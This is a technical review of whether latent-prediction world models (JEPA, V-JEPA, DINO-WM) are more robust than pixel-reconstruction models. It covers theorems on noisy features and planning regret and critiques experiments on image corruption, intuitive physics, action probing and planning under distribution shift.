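*How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* studies training in deep linear networks, in which several layers of weights multiply together. It finds that JEPAs are biased towards features with high regression coefficients, even in a simplified setting where both objectives learn similar representations. A feature's regression coefficient ρ is the covariance between its values in the input and the target, divided by its variance in the input, so a feature with a lot of unpredictable variation has a low ρ.

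A single feature is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the encoder has L layers and the predictor has one, and each layer multiplies the feature by the same weight u. (If the weights start equal, they stay equal.) The target passes through the same encoder, with a stopped gradient. The best prediction of the target's latent value is ρ times the input's latent value, so the predictor's weight settles at ρ. Each encoder layer has the same weight, so the whole encoder multiplies the feature by ρ^L.

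If the model instead has to output the target itself, the L + 1 layers together must multiply the feature by ρ. The encoder's share of that is ρ^(L/(L+1)). With five layers, the difference is large:

| Regression coefficient | Encoder weight, latent prediction | Encoder weight, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.56 |

Latent prediction gives the more influential feature 19 times the weight of the other, while reconstruction gives it only 1.6 times as much. Depth magnifies the effect of a moderate difference in ρ.

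The regression coefficient ρ also affects how fast the features grow. For a feature with covariance c, the weight u grows at a rate of c·u^(2L)·(1 − u/ρ) under latent prediction and c·u^L·(1 − u^(L+1)/ρ) under reconstruction. When u is 0.1, the factor in parentheses for latent prediction is 0.89 for the more influential feature and 0.80 for the less influential one. For reconstruction, it is almost 1 for both features. So between two features with equal covariance, latent prediction learns the more influential one faster from early in training.

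This gives some theoretical support to the claim that latent prediction plays down unpredictable detail without any rule about relevance. But a static background has a regression coefficient of 1, so its weight doesn't shrink, however many layers there are. A feature with a weight of 0.03 also still affects the latent state. If it became 100 times stronger at test time, it would move the latent state three times as much as it would have at its original strength with a weight of 1.

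*VJEPA* also has a proposition about invariance to nuisance variation. It compares the two objectives to principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, and canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions most correlated between two sets of data. It proves that the model's latent states can contain enough information for optimal control even if the model never reconstructs pixels.

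### When does a JEPA recover the true variables?

So far the question has been what an encoder leaves out. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, ask when it captures everything. They imagine a world with N hidden variables z, such as an object's position and colour, which an unknown and possibly very complicated function g turns into images. The variables are independent, each follows a standard bell curve, and they change from one observation to the next by

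z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is the correlation between successive values. The encoder outputs N numbers, and the training loss is the squared distance between the latent states of successive observations. The theorem assumes that SIGReg has fully succeeded, so that the latent states follow an isotropic Gaussian.

Under these conditions, the smallest possible loss is 2(1 − ρ)N, and an encoder reaches it only if it returns the true variables up to a rotation or reflection. The encoder therefore has to undo g without being given g.

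The proof works because applying a nonlinear function to a variable makes it harder to predict. If z has a correlation of ρ = 0.9 with its next value, a standardised version of z² has a correlation of only 0.81 with its own next value, and a cubic feature has 0.729. In general, a Hermite polynomial of degree d has a correlation of ρ^d. If the encoder's output gets 90% of its variance from z and 10% from the squared feature, its correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891, and its loss is 0.218 instead of the minimum of 0.2.

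Real training never reaches the exact minimum, so the paper also bounds the error of a nearly optimal encoder. If the loss exceeds the minimum by Δ and the latent covariance differs from the identity matrix by ε, the mean squared error in recovering z is at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = Δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

In the example, Δ is 0.018 and ε is 0, so D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. The true error is about 0.103, so the bound is quite tight. The bound is much weaker for observations close together in time. With ρ = 0.99, the same excess loss gives a bound of 1.7, which is more than the variance of the variable.

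The recovery theorem requires the latent numbers only to be uncorrelated with variance 1, but it requires the world's variables to be Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and statistics that don't change over time, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which every optimal encoder of this kind is linear. They tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian process, a linear map between the true angles and the latent state explained up to 95% of the variance. When they used recordings of a trained agent, it never explained more than 50%. The recordings violated several assumptions, including the Gaussian distribution and the equal correlation of the two joints. Whether the guarantee applies can therefore depend on the policy that collects the data, even when the arm and the camera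 are the same.

### Why rotation matters for planning

A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so a planner that looks for actions ending close to the goal will find the same plan in a rotated latent space as in the true one. Klindt and colleagues prove this for any cost function that rotation doesn't change, provided that the planner knows how actions change the latent state. Their theory doesn't show how to learn the effects of actions.

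Latent prediction alone gives no such guarantee. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social-JEPA* that if an encoder and predictor have zero prediction error, applying any invertible linear map to the latent states and adjusting the predictor to match keeps the error at zero. Such a map could stretch one variable by a factor of 10 and shrink another by the same factor. A linear probe could still read both, but a planner that measured distance would give far too much weight to the first and hardly any to the second. The rule on the latent distribution limits the possible maps to rotations.

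The recovery theorem fits awkwardly with LeCun's argument. Lighting is one of the hidden variables the paper lists, and every variable in its Gaussian world is equally predictable, so the ideal latent state includes lighting along with the rest. Any robustness would come from keeping lighting separate from position, so that a probe could read position under any lighting. But if a planner measured the distance between the current latent state and the goal's, a difference in lighting would still count toward that distance.

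An encoder with fewer outputs than the world has variables must leave something out. In the paper's simulations, such encoders recovered some variables well and the rest poorly. Which variables an encoder keeps is the open question that matters most for nuisance variation.

### When the Gaussian rule rewards noise

Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, constructs worlds in which a penalty like SIGReg's makes an encoder keep nuisance variation that prediction alone would drop. In one, each observation combines one of 513 scenes with 512 random binary values that change between views of the same scene. An encoder that outputs only the scene has zero prediction error, but its outputs are far from Gaussian because they take only 513 values and two of the scenes account for half of all observations. An encoder that outputs only the random values predicts badly, but its outputs are much closer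 to Gaussian.

| What the encoder outputs | Prediction loss | Gaussian penalty | Total, with penalty weighted by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the scene | 0 | 108.8 | 2.18 |
| Only the random values | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.27 |

Xu proves that every optimal encoder in this world retains some of the random variation. The guaranteed share is small, just over 0.015% of the latent variance, and the world is contrived. The result doesn't contradict the recovery theorem, because a finite set of scenes isn't Gaussian. But it shows that good pairs of views aren't enough to make a Gaussian-regularised JEPA discard whatever differs between them.

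A second experiment in the same paper shows that ignoring those differences can be a mistake. Each observation has a scene S and a detail U, each equal to 1 or −1, and a binary token depends on S + 2U. JEPA training treats U as a nuisance because it changes between views. Xu trained linear classifiers on the frozen encoders' outputs, with slight noise added. The loss was 0.674 for a JEPA with uncorrelated outputs of variance 1, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. It was 0.387 for an encoder trained to predict the token. When the token didn't depend on U, the JEPA was slightly better, though that test used only one encoder seed.

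### From prediction error to planning regret

A world model can predict well on average and still lead a planner to choose bad actions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, limit how far this can go. They define planning regret as the probability of reaching the goal with the best possible actions, minus the probability with the actions that the planner chooses. For a plan of one step, they prove that

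average regret ≤ 2c₀√R

where R is the pretraining risk for the worst action, measured as explained below, and c₀ depends on how common the goals are compared with the starting observations. For T steps, the bound is 2Tc₃√R, with a similar constant c₃. Cutting the risk to a quarter halves either bound, and doubling the length of the plan doubles the second one.

To analyse the risk, the paper represents each action by a matrix with a row for every possible current observation and a column for every possible next one. Each entry is the normalised frequency of that pair. Training a JEPA is then equivalent to approximating this matrix by one of rank k, where k is the number of dimensions in the latent state. (The proof uses a loss with a contrastive term to prevent collapse, rather than SIGReg or an EMA target.) The smallest possible risk, called the approximation error, is the sum of the squared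 singular values after the kth. Singular values measure the strength of the separate patterns linking current and next observations. The approximation error falls as k grows.

A model trained on limited data also has sample error, because it partly fits chance patterns in its training set. The bound on this error typically rises with k and falls with the number of samples. The best latent state is therefore intermediate in size. Cui and colleagues treat predicting the raw input as the limiting case, in which the encoder returns each observation unchanged. In their analysis, such a model has no approximation error but the largest sample error.

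To see what this implies for different kinds of background, suppose an object has 10 possible positions, each action moves every position to a different one, and the image has one of 100 backgrounds, for 1,000 possible images. If the background changes at random at every step, only 10 singular values are above zero, so a latent state of 10 numbers can have no approximation error. If the background never changes, all 1,000 singular values equal 1, and a latent state of 10 numbers leaves an error of 990. The theory thus agrees with the linear example that ignoring a static background adds much more error than ignoring a flickering one.

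The theorem for multi-step plans assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the current observation and action completely determine the next observation. The paper defends this assumption as a property of real dynamic systems. It may hold for a robot arm, but it doesn't hold for noisy camera images, and random detail in images is the main reason for preferring latent prediction.

The same assumption makes the bound very loose. In a deterministic environment, the matrix has a singular value of 1 for every distinct observation that can come next. With 1,000 of these and a latent state of 192 numbers, the approximation error is at least 808. This puts the bound on regret above 50 even for a single step, although regret is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1. The theorem is more useful for understanding how errors add up over a plan than for estimating their size.

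The proofs also assume that the planner finds the best action sequence according to its model, and that the goals are on average equally likely after every action. The comparison with raw-input prediction is less rigorous than the theorems. A matrix for 1,000 images can need 1,000 latent dimensions even if each image has only 10 pixels, so returning the pixels unchanged doesn't guarantee zero approximation error. A higher upper bound for one method also doesn't prove that its actual error is higher. The paper's planning experiments, in which latent prediction tolerated noise better, are separate evidence of a difference in actual error.

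### What happens when the test distribution changes

The results on augmentations and influential features concern noise in the training data. The planning bound covers new samples only if they come from the training distribution. None of these theorems bounds a model's error under a shifted test distribution. No published theorem appears to do so for latent prediction, or to show that its error under such a shift is lower than that of generative pretraining.

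The recovery theorem comes closest to proving robustness to distribution shift. A Gaussian gives some probability to every region, so an encoder that recovers the true variables exactly will do so almost everywhere. A linear probe trained on its latent states would therefore remain accurate if the true state shifted, for example if some positions or colours became more common. But this requires exact recovery, and the error bound for realistic encoders is an average over the training distribution. If the test situations made up 1% of that distribution, their average error could be 100 times the overall average. In the earlier example, the bound would rise from 0.11 to 11, for variables with a variance of 1. This reasoning applies to any model with a known average error, whichever objective trained it.

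A new camera or unfamiliar lighting is harder still, because it changes g, the function that turns the world's variables into images. The encoder learned to undo the old function, and the theorem doesn't restrict what the encoder does with images from a new one. The constant in the planning bound also grows as a starting observation becomes rarer in training. It is infinite for an observation that has zero probability in training, so the bound guarantees nothing there.

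*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) concerns models with equivariant encoders. An encoder is equivariant to rotation, for example, if rotating the input changes the latent state in a fixed, known way. What a model learns about an object in one orientation can then carry over to orientations it has never seen. This is a claim about new conditions, but the generalisation comes from a symmetry that the designers chose beforehand and could also build into a generative model.

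## What do comparisons of image and video encoders show?

No theorem covers a shifted test distribution, so any evidence for robustness has to come from experiments. The simplest experiments, which involve no planning, compare an encoder trained with a latent loss to one trained by reconstruction. Researchers measure how much useful information each extracts from images or videos as these become noisier or less familiar.

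### Training on damaged photographs

Alongside their theorems, Van Assel and colleagues ran such a comparison on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They compared a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in the pixels of hidden patches, with DINO and BYOL, which use joint embedding. They corrupted the photographs using ImageNet-C, a standard set of image corruptions with five severity levels. They then trained each encoder, froze it, and used a linear probe to predict the class of each photograph. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent at the mildest and strongest severity.

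| Corruption | DINO | BYOL | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 68.7 → 60.2 | 66.7 → 58.7 | 64.9 → 46.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 67.6 → 59.0 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 61.6 → 44.8 |
| Zoom blur | 69.4 → 64.9 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 |
| Average relative drop | 10.5% | 12.4% | 25.1% |

The masked autoencoder does worse by any measure, not just by relative drop. It was 4 to 6 points behind DINO at the mildest severity and 13 to 14 points behind at the strongest.

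But the damage was probably not new at test time. For each experiment, the researchers made a damaged copy of the dataset in which each photograph's corruption stayed the same throughout training. In their related experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the main test used the same corruption at the same severity as the training images. If they did the same for ImageNet-100, each score at severity 5 comes from an encoder that also trained at severity 5. The "drop" would then compare encoders trained on two different datasets, rather than measure how one encoder's score changes when conditions worsen. The experiment would therefore test learning from noisy data, which is also what the theorems are about.

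The comparison between objectives also has problems. BYOL used a ResNet-50, whereas DINO and the masked autoencoder used vision transformers of the same size. Comparing DINO with the masked autoencoder is therefore cleaner, but each method kept its own standard augmentations. DINO's include blurring the image and changing its colours, while the masked autoencoder's only crop and flip it. DINO's training therefore encouraged it to ignore blur, and it's hard to know how much of its advantage comes from that.

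The linear probe may also favor DINO. Van Assel and colleagues note that reconstruction encoders often need fine-tuning, meaning further training of the encoder itself on the task, before they can compete. A linear probe can only use information that is already in a convenient form. The researchers didn't report fine-tuned scores for this experiment, so some of the masked autoencoder's missing accuracy may reflect information that is present but hard for the probe to use. (Generative classifiers, which choose a label with the generative model itself, don't need a probe.)

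Even without these problems, DINO and BYOL differ from a world model because they match two views of one photograph and never predict a future state. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a predictor would keep working in a new environment.

The CIFAR-10 experiments also show that joint embedding can be fragile when the augmentations don't suit the corruption. For some corruptions, SimCLR's accuracy fell from about 80% to 40% as severity increased, while a supervised network with the same augmentations declined much less. Adding fog to VICReg's augmentations raised its accuracy on the foggiest images from 43.5% to 70.9%. This agrees with the theorem that more data can't make up for badly chosen augmentations.

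One version of the CIFAR-10 experiment introduced a distribution shift by training the encoders on damaged images and testing them on clean ones. Adding the same type of damage to the augmentations improved accuracy in 85% of the settings for BYOL and VICReg, and in 69% for SimCLR. The experiment didn't include a reconstruction model.

### Detecting impossible events

V-JEPA is closer to what LeCun proposed, since it predicts the latent states of missing parts of a video. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas, LeCun and colleagues (2025) tested whether V-JEPA had learned how objects behave.

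The researchers borrowed a method from infant studies, which have found that infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. V-JEPA receives two nearly identical clips, one of which is physically impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and isn't there when it should reappear. As each clip plays, V-JEPA predicts the latent states of the coming frames, and the researchers measure the distance from these predictions to the latent states of the actual frames. They call this distance "surprise". The clip with the higher average surprise counts as the model's choice of the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA was not trained on this task.

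For comparison, the researchers tested VideoMAEv2, which also learns by filling in hidden parts of videos but predicts pixels (after rescaling each patch to a standard brightness and contrast). They measured its surprise as its error in predicting those pixels. They also tested two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because these models output text, the researchers asked them which clip was impossible.

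V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. The other models did only slightly better than untrained networks. Untrained networks are a better baseline than 50% because some of the clips contain accidental clues. On GRASP's tests of whether objects need support, for example, untrained networks averaged 58%.

V-JEPA was trained on natural videos, mostly from the internet. IntPhys and GRASP consist of simulated scenes, and InfLevel-lab consists of real footage from a laboratory. None of the three was in the training data, and Garrido and colleagues describe all of them as out of distribution. Results on these benchmarks are therefore better evidence of generalisation than results on the damaged photographs.

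However, the experiment has no score for familiar conditions, so we can't calculate a relative drop or effective robustness for any of the models. VideoMAEv2 might have learned some physics from its training videos and failed to apply it to simulated scenes, or it might have learned very little physics. Only the first would be a failure of robustness. We would need pairs of possible and impossible clips that looked like the training videos to tell which happened.

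The scores also don't clearly rise with visual similarity to the training data, since V-JEPA did worst on InfLevel-lab, the benchmark with real footage. It did poorly there partly because two of the three properties tested depend on an earlier clip, which shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA can process only a few seconds of video at a time, so it couldn't use this information.

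V-JEPA was also much better at some properties than others. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA averaged 98% on support and 75% on gravity over five training runs, against 58% and 55% for untrained networks. It showed no significant gain on collisions, on whether solid objects can pass through each other, or on whether objects keep their colour. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the low frame rate and the rarity of object interactions in the training videos could explain the first two failures. V-JEPA might fail on colour because it drops detail, since an encoder that ignores colour can't detect that a red ball has turned blue. Garrido and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

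Comparing clips in pairs makes the task much easier, because anything else hard to predict about the scene affects both clips. On IntPhys's private test set, the largest V-JEPA chose wrongly on fewer than 0.3% of pairs for every property, while people erred on between 12.5% and 30%. When the researchers scored clips individually, the largest V-JEPA's error rates rose to between 19% and 30%. That was still better than people, but the smaller V-JEPA's error rates were 40% or more.

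### Was it the latent loss?

Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA in several ways to find out what its success depended on. In earlier work, hiding random patches instead of large blocks had lowered its accuracy on ordinary video classification by about 20 points, but it lowered accuracy on IntPhys by only about 5. A model with 115 million parameters still scored over 85%, and one trained on just 128 hours of unique tutorial video scored over 70% on every property in IntPhys. They conclude that this success comes from predicting in latent space in general rather than from a particular design choice.

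These experiments tested only V-JEPA models and never replaced the latent target with pixels while keeping the data and everything else the same. The evidence against pixel prediction here comes from VideoMAEv2, which had different training data and a somewhat different prediction task.

Garrido and colleagues' own results suggest that the difference in data could matter. When they trained V-JEPA only on Something-Something v2, which contains short clips of motions such as throwing or uncovering an object, it scored close to chance, about as badly as VideoMAEv2. The amount of video is unlikely to be the main reason, because 128 hours of tutorials were enough for V-JEPA to do better. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that the data and prediction tasks differ, and say their results don't rule out learning physics by pixel prediction.

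Measuring surprise by prediction error may also put a pixel model at a disadvantage. If a ball vanishes in front of a tree, VideoMAEv2's error on the leaves adds to its surprise in both the possible and the impossible clip, and random differences in that error could hide the effect of the missing ball. Ignoring the leaves is the benefit that LeCun claims for latent prediction, so the latent model's advantage is legitimate if the aim is to detect impossible events from prediction errors. But the comparison doesn't show whether VideoMAEv2's latent states contain the same knowledge, which a probe might find.

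### More complicated scenes

The result has not carried over well to a harder benchmark. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests models on four principles: objects continue to exist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. The new clips have moving shadows, changing light, more natural obstructions and sometimes a moving camera. Most models scored around 50%, while people were nearly perfect.

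In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) used this benchmark to compare models with better-matched training data. They trained a V-JEPA on SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children, and compared it with a VideoMAE that other researchers had trained on the same collection.

| Model | Training videos | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
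|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam | 50% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over a million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |
| People | | 96% |

The V-JEPA in the fourth row came from Garrido and colleagues' experiment with 128 hours of tutorials. It had scored above 70% on every property in the original IntPhys, which uses simple simulated scenes, but it was barely better than chance on the more complicated scenes here. We can't attribute the drop to appearance alone, because the events are also harder to follow.

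V-JEPA and VideoMAE did about equally badly on SAYCam, so the result favors neither latent prediction nor reconstruction. If neither model can do the task, the test can't be used to compare their robustness. Su and colleagues also measured surprise frame by frame and found very similar curves for possible and impossible clips, so small fluctuations could determine which clip had the higher average surprise.

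### Reading a robot's actions from its videos

Encoders can also be compared by testing whether their latent states contain information that a robot would need. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers on world models, cites a probing study as showing that prediction, rather than reconstruction, makes the latent states of video models relevant to action. The study, *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (Yeom, Kim and colleagues, 2026), makes the same claim in its subtitle. In the text, however, Yeom and colleagues are more cautious and say that their comparison of encoders doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

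The study compared ten encoders on videos from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A small neural network received the latent states of two consecutive frames and had to identify the action between them, given as three numbers for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The score, R², is 1 if the network identifies every action perfectly, 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average action, and negative if it does worse. The main results come from four tasks that were not in the network's training data.

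The researchers tested each pretrained encoder frozen, then again after fine-tuning it on inverse dynamics, the task of identifying actions that helped Sobal and colleagues' model find the controlled dot. They trained their own pixel-diffusion model, DIFF, from scratch, with and without this task in its loss. The table shows six of the ten encoders. The last column gives the score with inverse dynamics training under the most harmful of seven image corruptions.

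| Encoder | Pretraining | Without action training | With action training | With action training, worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent prediction on video | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (smaller) | Latent prediction on video | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| VideoMAE | Pixel reconstruction on video | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| DIFF | Pixel diffusion on LIBERO videos | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
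| Web-DINO | Latent loss on still images | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| SDXL VAE | Pixel reconstruction on still images | −0.55 | −0.41 | −2.20 |

The scores without action training don't support Wang and colleagues' summary. VideoMAE, which learned by reconstructing pixels, did slightly better than V-JEPA 2. The large gap is between encoders trained on video and those trained on still images, and both groups include encoders trained with latent losses and encoders trained with pixel losses. Video shows how things move, which is information the probe needs. But the encoders also differ in size and training data, so this comparison can't establish the cause either.

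Even the small gap between the two frozen video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, may not mean much, because the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of encoder. When Yeom and colleagues probed V-JEPA 2 layer by layer, it scored 0.52 at the fifteenth layer and 0.39 at the twenty-second.

V-JEPA 2 overtook VideoMAE after fine-tuning, mainly because the probe recovered the arm's rotation more accurately. In a more controlled experiment, with equal fine-tuning steps for both encoders and results averaged over two training runs, V-JEPA 2 was only slightly ahead, scoring 0.86 to VideoMAE's 0.83.

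This experiment also included two controls, shown below.

| Fine-tuning | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Identify the true action | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Identify a shuffled action | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Predict the next latent state | 0.33 | 0.45 |

When the researchers shuffled the actions so that they no longer matched the frames, both encoders performed worse than without fine-tuning. Extra training on robot videos alone therefore does not explain the improvement.

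The last row is the most interesting for this topic because it shows latent prediction as a world model would use it, with the true action as an input. This made the actions harder to read from both encoders. One possible reason is that the encoder doesn't need to represent the action if the predictor already has it. Yeom and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why DIFF's score fell from 0.26 to −0.32 when it was given the actions as an input during training. So in these experiments, learning to identify actions makes latent states informative about them, and neither objective for predicting frames is a substitute.

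The scores also depend heavily on the test tasks. When the researchers tested the frozen encoders on all 26 tasks instead of only the four held-out ones, V-JEPA 2's score fell from 0.45 to −0.01 and VideoMAE's from 0.47 to −0.19. V-JEPA 2's score fell less, but neither encoder was useful for identifying actions across the full set. On CALVIN, another robot benchmark, encoders trained on still images scored between 0.77 and 0.81 after fine-tuning, close to the video encoders. Yeom and colleagues think this may be because CALVIN has only four fixed environments, where the appearance of a scene can reveal a lot about the action.

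### Corruption that first appears at test time

The corruptions in the same study are a better test of robustness than the damaged photographs, because the researchers trained the probe on clean frames and damaged only the test frames. They used three levels of Gaussian noise, two of colour change and two of blur.

Without fine-tuning, both kinds of video encoder failed under visual corruption. V-JEPA 2's R² fell from 0.40 to −4.66 under its worst corruption, and VideoMAE's fell from 0.46 to −2.54. An R² of −4.66 means the probe's squared error was 5.66 times what it would have been if the probe had always guessed the average action. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, V-JEPA 2 scored −1.18 and VideoMAE −2.54, so their order depends on the corruption. There's little point in ranking scores this bad, but V-JEPA 2's show that latent prediction doesn't automatically train an encoder to ignore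 new visual noise.

Fine-tuning on actions made V-JEPA 2 much more robust. Under the strongest noise it scored 0.66, a relative drop of 21%, while VideoMAE fell to 0.11, a drop of 85%. V-JEPA 2 had only a modest lead on clean frames, so that lead is unlikely to explain such a large difference. This is the best result for latent prediction among these tests, and Yeom and colleagues say it is consistent with the idea that latent objectives depend less on pixels.

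V-JEPA 2.1 also learned by latent prediction, but it did even worse than VideoMAE. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.82 on clean frames and 0.01 under the strongest noise. Its smaller size might explain its fragility, as might the fact that it learned partly by imitating a larger model. The difference between the two V-JEPA models is bigger than the difference between V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, so we can't attribute V-JEPA 2's robustness to the latent loss.

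Among the models that had learned to identify actions reasonably well, DIFF had the smallest relative drop. It scored 0.57 both on clean frames and under the strongest noise, and 0.46 under its worst corruption, a drop of 19%. V-JEPA 2 dropped 33% under its own worst corruption but still scored higher than DIFF.

DIFF had an advantage because its training included both LIBERO videos, which contain similar scenes, and Gaussian noise, which is part of diffusion training. Its steady score under noise is therefore mostly evidence about noise present in training. Still, the score shows that a model trained to predict pixels can tolerate damaged frames if its training resembles the test closely enough.

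Yeom and colleagues also used some of these encoders to help train robot policies, and the encoders with the best probe scores did not consistently produce the best policies.

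## Which objective does better when models are used for planning and control?

Probe scores therefore can't replace comparing the two objectives on planning and control tasks. Few tests on these tasks include both a latent-prediction model and a model trained on pixels, and in most that do, the models differ in several ways besides the loss.

### Changing the loss in one small network

Cui and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, to test their theory of planning regret. The agent controls the acceleration of a point on a plane and has to bring it within 0.08 of a target position. The model receives a list of numbers instead of an image. Some of the numbers depend on the point's position and velocity, while others are random and unrelated to the actions or the goal.

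Two models use the same encoder and recurrent predictor. One learns to predict the latent state three steps ahead, with a variance penalty. The other adds a decoder and learns to predict the observation three steps ahead. With each model, a planner searches for a good action sequence, carries out the first action and then plans again.

The two models did about equally well on short, easy tasks. The model that predicted observations fell behind as the tasks required more planning steps and as the noise level rose. The gap was widest on tasks that needed about 25 steps. (Cui and colleagues plot the success rates but don't list them.)

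This favors latent prediction, but "noise level" has an unusual meaning here. It is a weight w in the loss of the model that predicts observations:

loss = error on the informative numbers + w × error on the random numbers

Raising the noise level w changes the training of the model that predicts observations but not the other model's loss, so it could hurt only the model that predicts observations. It doesn't make the observations themselves noisier.

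Raising w probably hurts because data is limited. With unlimited data, the extra term would be a constant, like the flicker in the linear example, so raising w should do no harm. But in a batch of 100 examples, a random number and a useful feature typically have a chance correlation of about 0.1, so one seems to explain 1% of the other's variance. If w is 50 and the variances are equal, exploiting that coincidence reduces the loss as much as explaining half the variance of a useful feature. The next batch contains different coincidences, so training keeps pushing the weights in random directions. This fits the theory, in which predicting the raw input has the largest sample error.

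The planners also differ, since one compares the predicted latent state with the goal's latent state, while the other compares the predicted observation with the goal observation, including its random numbers. Both models have an encoder, so Cui and colleagues could have separated the effect of the training loss from that of the planning cost by planning in latent space with both. The random numbers were also present throughout training, so the experiment concerns noise in training and not a distribution shift.

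### Dreamer with and without reconstruction

Removing the decoder from a Dreamer agent could test the loss in a much more capable system. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) removed reconstruction from DreamerV3. They tested the agent on the DeepMind Visual Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, with the backgrounds replaced by unrelated real-world videos. MuDreamer was more robust to these distractions than DreamerV3, which they say sometimes fails to perceive elements necessary for the task.

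But MuDreamer does more than replace a pixel loss with a latent one. It learns its latent states by predicting expected future rewards and the actions the agent has just taken. Rewards give the encoder direct information about what matters for the task. Actions help too, as they did in the slow-features experiments. MuDreamer also did better than other agents without reconstruction, so removing the decoder can't fully explain its success.

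*Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) keeps Dreamer's decoder but has it reconstruct only the task-relevant parts of each image, which exact segmentation masks pick out. Ordinary Dreamer failed on all six control tasks when trained with visual distractions. The modified agent earned about as much reward as a Dreamer trained without distractions, though it did worse at making a simulated cheetah run and better at swinging up a pole.

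So the problem was reconstructing the wrong pixels, rather than reconstruction itself. This supports LeCun's claim that a loss on the data uses capacity on irrelevant detail, but it also means that moving the loss into latent space isn't the only remedy. However, masks require someone to decide which pixels matter. The paper also tests approximate masks from a segmentation model fine-tuned on examples. Since the distractions were present in training, these results don't show how either agent would handle a new one.

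### New walls, shapes and numbers of particles

DINO-WM was an early success for latent prediction under distribution shift. Zhou and colleagues trained it on recordings without rewards and tested it on configurations not in the recordings. In WallRandom, the agent must get through a door, with the wall and door in new positions. In PushObj, it must push an object with a new shape, after training on four others. In GranularRandom, it must gather particles into a square, with fewer than half as many particles as in training.

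The first two scores in the table are planning success rates. The third is the Chamfer distance, which measures how far the final arrangement of particles is from the intended one, so lower is better.

| Model | WallRandom | PushObj | GranularRandom |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 82% | 34% | 0.63 |
| Latent prediction with DINO's global vector | 64% | 18% | 1.36 |
| Latent prediction with R3M | 40% | 16% | 1.12 |
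| Latent prediction with ResNet | 40% | 14% | 0.98 |
| DreamerV3 | 76% | 18% | 1.53 |
| IRIS | 6% | 14% | 0.86 |

DreamerV3 and IRIS are the models trained on pixels. IRIS uses an autoencoder to turn each image into discrete tokens and then predicts the next tokens. R3M is an image encoder made for robotics, and the ResNet was trained to classify photographs.

DINO-WM came first on all three tasks, but on WallRandom it beat DreamerV3 by only 6 points. If Zhou and colleagues ran 50 episodes, as they did for the standard version of the task, DINO-WM succeeded 41 times and DreamerV3 38 times.

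The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice between latent states and pixels. With R3M or the ResNet, latent prediction succeeded on WallRandom about half as often as DreamerV3. All three alternative encoders also did worse than IRIS on GranularRandom. They reduce each image to a single vector, whereas DINO-WM, the best latent model, keeps a vector for every patch and so retains more spatial detail. Zhou and colleagues suggest that patches also help with numbers of particles not seen in training, because a single patch can resemble the training data even when the whole image doesn't.

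The standard versions of two tasks allow a rough comparison of relative drops, although the models had different training data there. From the standard wall task to WallRandom, DINO-WM's success rate fell from 96% to 82%, a relative drop of 15%, and DreamerV3's fell from 100% to 76%, a drop of 24%. From Push-T to PushObj, DINO-WM's fell from 90% to 34%, a drop of 62%, and DreamerV3's fell from 30% to 18%, a drop of 40%. By this measure, DINO-WM was more robust on the wall task and DreamerV3 was more robust on the pushing task, but DINO-WM had the higher success rate on both shifted tasks.

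DreamerV3 and IRIS were also at a disadvantage. They had to learn visual features from each task's recordings, while DINO-WM started with a pretrained encoder. They also normally learn from rewards, which Zhou and colleagues withheld, as Terver and colleagues mention when they describe the comparison. Withholding rewards hurt TD-MPC2 most. Its loss includes latent prediction, but it scored zero on all four standard tasks measured by success rate.

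One ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss. DINO-WM has an optional decoder for visualising its predictions, which normally doesn't affect the predictor's training. When Zhou and colleagues also trained the predictor on the decoder's pixel error, performance got worse. The encoder was frozen either way, so the difference must come from what the predictor learned. This is evidence against adding a pixel loss to this model, but the ablation doesn't involve distribution shift.

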